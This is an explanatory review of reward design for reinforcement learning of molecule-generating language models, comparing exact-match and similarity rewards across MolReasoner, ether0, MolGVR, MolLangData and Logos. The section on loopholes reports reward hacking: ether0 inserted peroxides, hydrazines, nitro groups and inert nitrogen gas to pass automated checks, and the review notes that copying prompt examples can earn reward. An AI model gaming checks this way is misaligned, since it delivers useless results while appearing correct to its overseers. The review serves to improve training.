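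In the constructed example of an unsure model, the blend shares two of its three pieces with each of the three possible references. MolReasoner's fragment term averages the blend's Jaccard similarity of 1/2 and recall of 2/3, so the blend scores 0.583 whichever reference is right. Answering with one of the references scores 1 if it is the right one and 0.267 otherwise, for an expected score of 0.511, so the blend still earns more on average even though it is certain to be wrong.

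The functional-group term almost removes this preference. If the pieces are functional groups, the blend always has one group missing and one extra, and scores 0.513, while a true reference has an expected score of 0.509. The scores are close because the exponential subtracts more for the first errors than for later ones, which favours answers that are sometimes exactly right over answers that are always nearly right. Doubling the exponent would reverse the order, with 0.38 for a true reference and 0.26 for the blend, but it would also weaken the signal for a model whose answers are all far from the reference.

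## Exact-match and mixed rewards in other chemistry models

MolReasoner's reward scores an almost correct molecule nearly as high as the correct one. Teams that train language models to write molecules disagree about whether a near miss should earn any reward. With partial credit, a model that rarely gets a whole structure right can still learn which of its attempts came closest. But a near miss is a different compound, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more common. Four other teams use stricter rewards, ranging from exact match alone to similarity plus a bonus for the correct molecule.

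### What a near miss earns

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters from the research organisation FutureHouse. It reasons in words and answers with a molecule or a reaction. The basic reward is

$$r=\text{format}\times\text{accuracy}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The accuracy check depends on the task. If the prompt is a chemical name or a description, a program puts the answer and the reference into canonical form, including stereochemistry, and requires them to be identical.

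The team made two exceptions. One task gives the model only a molecular formula and some background on the organism that contains the compound. That isn't enough to determine the structure, so any answer with a Morgan similarity of at least 0.7 counts as correct. The team also trained specialist models before merging them into one, and one specialist received a reward of 0.5 when its molecule had the right formula but failed the other requirements. The final stage of training, on all tasks together, had no such partial credit.

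The reward in *MolGVR* is almost as strict:

$$r=0.9\,r_{acc}+0.1\,r_{fmt}$$

Here $r_{acc}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. The format term $r_{fmt}$ is 1 if the model writes six tagged notes about the structure, such as the molecular formula and the rings, before its answer. It is 0.2 if the response has only the end-of-reasoning marker and a boxed answer, and 0 for anything else.

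Cai, He and colleagues (2026), in *MolLangData*, combine similarity with exact match. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on descriptions that are meant to specify the whole structure, with the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the response contains no SMILES string}\\ -0.4 & \text{if the string is not a valid molecule}\\ T+0.4\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{exact match}]+0.1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the Morgan similarity to the reference. Responses longer than 2,048 tokens also lose up to 0.4.

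Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logos*, use more terms. They compare molecules through InChI, a standard identifier that gives each molecule one string:

$$r=0.2\,E+0.2\,L+0.1\,(T_{MACCS}+T_{RDKit}+T_{Morgan})+0.1\,(B_1+B_2+B_3+B_4)$$

$E$ is 1 for an exact match, and $L$ is the edit-distance similarity of the two InChI strings. The four $B$ terms cover the output format, a minimum reasoning length, and penalties for excessive length and for copying from the prompt. The separate weight of 0.1 for each fingerprint is an assumption, since Wen and colleagues don't state it explicitly.

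The copying penalty is needed because many prompts include example descriptions with their molecules. An example is normally a different molecule from the target, so copying it earns nothing under exact match but can earn a lot under similarity. The penalty reduces the reward if the reasoning contains words such as "example", and its term in the reward drops to zero if the answer is one of the example molecules. If a copied molecule loses nothing else, the penalty is weak, because a copy with a similarity of 0.5 on every measure would lose 0.1 and still earn 0.25 from the similarity terms.

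Now suppose that a well-formatted answer is the wrong molecule but scores 0.9 on every similarity measure in the reward.

| Reward | Right molecule | Near miss | Near miss as a share of the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolReasoner | 2.0 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| Logos | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| MolLangData | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| MolGVR | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| ether0 (descriptions) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

On ether0's task with only a formula and an organism, the same near miss would earn the full reward.

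### How GRPO changes the gaps

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the shares in the table don't carry over directly to training. For example, in a group of two with one correct molecule and one near miss, all five rewards produce the same advantages, +1 and −1.

The differences reappear in larger groups. The next table is for a group of eight well-formatted answers: the right molecule, a near miss with a similarity of 0.9, and six poor answers with a similarity of 0.4. In the last column, a seventh poor answer replaces the right molecule.

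| Reward | Right molecule | Near miss | Each poor answer | Near miss when no answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolReasoner | +1.93 | +1.51 | −0.57 | +2.65 |
| Logos, MolLangData | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | +2.65 |
| MolGVR, ether0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

Logos and MolLangData share a row because both make an exact match worth 0.4 times as much as perfect similarity, and standardisation removes their other differences here. Either reward reinforces the near miss 38% as strongly as the right molecule, compared with 78% for MolReasoner's reward. The two exact-match rewards make the near miss less likely, to the same degree as the poor answers.

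A fixed bonus also helps account for some differences between molecules that fingerprints miss. MolReasoner's reward differs by only 0.03 out of 2 between octadecanoic and hexadecanoic acid, while Cai's differs by 0.4 out of 1.5.

The bonus matters most when the model can't tell which molecule a description refers to. In the constructed example of the unsure model, the blend has an expected similarity of 1/2, compared with 7/15 for a real candidate. A bonus of 0.4 for an exact match raises the real candidate's expected reward to 0.60 and leaves the blend's at 0.50. Any bonus above 0.1 would make guessing a real candidate the better choice.

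Whether GRPO preserves this depends on what the group contains. If it contains only the blend and one reference, the blend's average advantage is still +1/3. If it contains the blend and all three references, the blend's average advantage is −0.15 with the bonus and +0.08 without it. The bonus therefore works only if groups are large and varied enough to include the right answer.

Standardisation can also enlarge a reward term that was meant to be minor. If all eight of MolGVR's answers are wrong and one lacks the tagged notes, that one gets a reward of 0.02 and the other seven get 0.1. Standardising turns these rewards into −2.65 and +0.38, so the update depends only on formatting.

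In Cai's training, the length penalty can have the same effect when all eight answers are right. A 14,000-token response loses 0.16 and a short one loses nothing, so the penalty alone determines the advantages. This probably helps explain why the average response fell from 14,304 tokens to 1,264 during reinforcement learning. The side effect was useful here because the shorter responses were also right more often.

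### When a whole group fails

An exact-match reward teaches the model nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong or every answer is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If a model's success rate is 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 4% with four answers and 8% with eight. DeepSeek-R1, the model that generated ether0's first training examples, was correct less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks.

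Narayanan and colleagues found that groups with identical rewards could make up 90% of a batch. To reduce this share, they kept a list of problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers and drew part of each batch from it. In a test on predicting reaction products, about 30% of groups had differing rewards at the start. Without the list, that share fell to nearly 20% as the model learned to solve more of the problems. With the list, it rose quickly to between 50% and 60% and stayed above 40%, and accuracy on held-out problems rose faster.

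This saves computation, but a problem can get onto the list only after the model has solved it at least once. In the release announcement for *ether0*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) describe a task for which they had no SFT examples. Accuracy stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, until the model happened to get some answers right and began to improve. An exact-match reward can therefore work from a starting accuracy of about zero, but only if the model samples a right answer by luck. A typical training step for an ether0 specialist involved several hundred answers, so 100 steps amount to tens of thousands of attempts.

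Graded rewards avoid most of this waste, but eight perfect answers of acceptable length still earn the same reward under Cai's formula. The team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones until the batch is full.

The usual solution is to run SFT until exact matches are common. MolGVR's generator got 46% of the ChEBI-20 test molecules right before reinforcement learning. Even then, many groups probably provided no learning signal. Giving the generator five attempts per description instead of one raised its score only to 55%, which means it got most descriptions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

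### Right molecules that earn nothing

*MolGVR* compares raw strings during training. If the reference for lactic acid is `CC(O)C(=O)O`, a model that writes the same molecule as `OC(=O)C(C)O` gets a reward of 0.1 instead of 1. In a group of those two answers, both are correct, but one gets a normalized advantage of +1 and the other −1. A wrong molecule whose string is close to the reference also gets 0.1.

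The MolGVR team chose this method to avoid the computation needed to convert every sampled answer to canonical form. That computation can't be prohibitive, because the ether0 and MolLangData teams both did the conversion during training. Skipping it probably did limited harm, since SFT had already taught the model the dataset's convention for writing molecules, which most right answers would follow. The evaluation converts the strings, so it credits right answers that the reward would have missed.

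Raw-string matching can fail to reward a correct molecule, but it can't give the accuracy reward to a wrong one. Fingerprint similarity, by contrast, can reward a wrong molecule.

### Loopholes in right-or-wrong checks

A model has little room to exploit an exact-match reward if the reference is correct. But many of ether0's tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or changing a molecule to make it more soluble, have no single reference. For these tasks, a program checks whether the answer meets the requirements. The reward is still 0 or 1, but the model found ways to pass the check with useless molecules.

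To use up the required number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, which contain a bond between two oxygens and are often unstable. To raise predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain a similar bond between two nitrogens. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, trained models and a standard drug-likeness score as extra checks, but the model could exploit these too.

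A comparison with known chemistry worked better. A program breaks the proposed molecule into its rings and each atom's surroundings up to two bonds away. The molecule passes only if every piece occurs in the team's collection of molecules that chemists have made. The model then started to overuse nitro groups, which are common in real molecules but undesirable in drugs. For the last 50 of the final stage's 434 steps, the team therefore gave an extra point only to right answers that had no nitro groups, peroxides or other unwanted features. This favored some right answers over others without giving credit for near misses.

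The Latent Space podcast's notes on an interview with Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, list further loopholes. The model added nitrogen gas, which can be bought but took no part in the reactions, and later used acid–base steps that move a single atom. White eventually built a large catalogue of purchasable compounds to close the loophole.

Checks based on the description also fail to catch most near misses. After training its generator, MolGVR used GPT-5.2 to turn each description into rules that a program can test, such as "contains a ketone" or "has one S centre". The generator got about 1,414 of the 3,300 ChEBI-20 test molecules wrong, and the rules caught only 183 of them. The other 87% were valid molecules that satisfied every rule. A second model corrected 36 of the 183, which raised exact match from 57.1% to 58.2%. The rules are useful for repairing answers, but as the only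 reward they would have given the full reward to more than 1,200 wrong molecules.

None of the four rewards tests whether the reasoning is true. MolGVR's format term checks that the six notes are present, and Logos is rewarded for reasoning longer than a minimum length. As ether0's accuracy rose, Arabic and Cyrillic characters and invented words such as "reductamol" appeared in its reasoning. Filtering out bad reasoning when merging the specialists raised test accuracy by a few percentage points.

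### What the training achieved

The table shows exact match and Morgan similarity before and after reinforcement learning. The MolGVR row is for the generator alone, without the later corrections.

| Model | Reward | Test set | Exact match before | Exact match after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolReasoner | Similarity | ChEBI-20 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 0.351 | 0.362 |
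| MolGVR generator | Exact match | ChEBI-20 | 46.4% | 57.1% | 0.802 | 0.844 |
| Logos, 4B | Mixed | ChEBI-20 | not reported | 55.9% | not reported | 0.857 |
| Cai's Qwen model | Mixed | MolLangData | 59.8% | 85.0% | 0.787 | 0.958 |

MolGVR's exact-match reward raised similarity by 0.042, although similarity wasn't part of the reward. MolReasoner's reward, which consisted mostly of similarity, raised it by 0.011. The starting models were too different for this comparison to show that exact match is the better reward, but MolGVR's result shows that a model can learn to write molecules more similar to the reference without partial credit.

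Some of MolGVR's gain came from greater reliability, since exact match rose by 10.7 points with one attempt per description but by only 4.1 points with five. When the team ran reinforcement learning on a version that had not learned to write the structural notes, exact match rose from 44.8% to 54.7%, but string BLEU fell from 0.83 to 0.61. A few very long faulty strings could explain the fall in BLEU.

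The results from Cai and colleagues are the best evidence against the concern that partial credit leaves a model stuck on near misses. Before reinforcement learning, 24% of the model's answers were valid but wrong, and afterwards 12% were. The average similarity of these wrong answers to the target, calculated from the published scores, rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

However, Cai's task is unusually favourable to a similarity reward. The descriptions average 261 words, and 98.6% of the 2,000 checked were enough to rebuild the exact molecule, so the model rarely had to choose between several molecules that fit. Many ChEBI-20 descriptions are much vaguer, so the same reward might do less well there.

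Logos and MolGVR allow a rough comparison on the same data. On ChEBI-20, Logos has slightly higher similarity and slightly fewer exact matches than MolGVR's generator, as expected from their rewards. On PCDes, another set of descriptions, Logos is ahead on exact match too, by 50.5% to 49.0%. The models and their SFT data differ, so gaps this small can't be attributed to the reward.

### MolReasoner's case against binary rewards

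Zhao and colleagues argue that binary rewards are inadequate for this kind of training, and compare MolReasoner with ether0. The two models differ in more than their rewards. MolReasoner has 7 billion parameters and specialised in translating between ChEBI-20 molecules and their descriptions. ether0 has 24 billion parameters and was trained on about 640,000 problems across 375 tasks and subtasks, most of them unrelated to descriptions. About 54,000 of those problems did ask for a molecule from a description, but they came from a different collection. Any gap between the models could come from these differences rather than the reward.

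The figures in *MolGVR* don't favour MolReasoner on exact match in any case:

| ChEBI-20 | ether0 | MolReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27% | 8% |
| Valid molecules | 73% | 97% |
| String BLEU | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Morgan similarity | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The model with the binary reward gets more than three times as many molecules right as MolReasoner, but MolReasoner scores much higher on validity and BLEU. This comparison can't establish whether binary rewards are better or worse.

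Their argument is stronger for models that almost never succeed than for MolReasoner, which succeeded 6.5% of the time after its warm-up. If every description had the same chance of success, 42% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one right answer. The true share must be lower because success is concentrated on the easier descriptions, but an exact-match reward would still have had some right answers to reinforce.

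Testing the claim requires training the same model on the same data and changing only the reward. MolGVR's ablation instead compares training with and without reinforcement learning, and Logos's removes the model-written reasoning from the training data. MolReasoner's experiments with different rewards come closer, but none uses an exact-match reward.

SWE-RL directly compared exact-match and graded-similarity rewards for code, and graded similarity performed better. That result may not carry over to molecules. For patches, exact matches were too rare to learn from, and requiring them was too strict because a different patch can also be correct. When a description is unambiguous, any molecule that differs from it is wrong, and after good SFT a model generates the right one often enough to learn from an exact-match reward.
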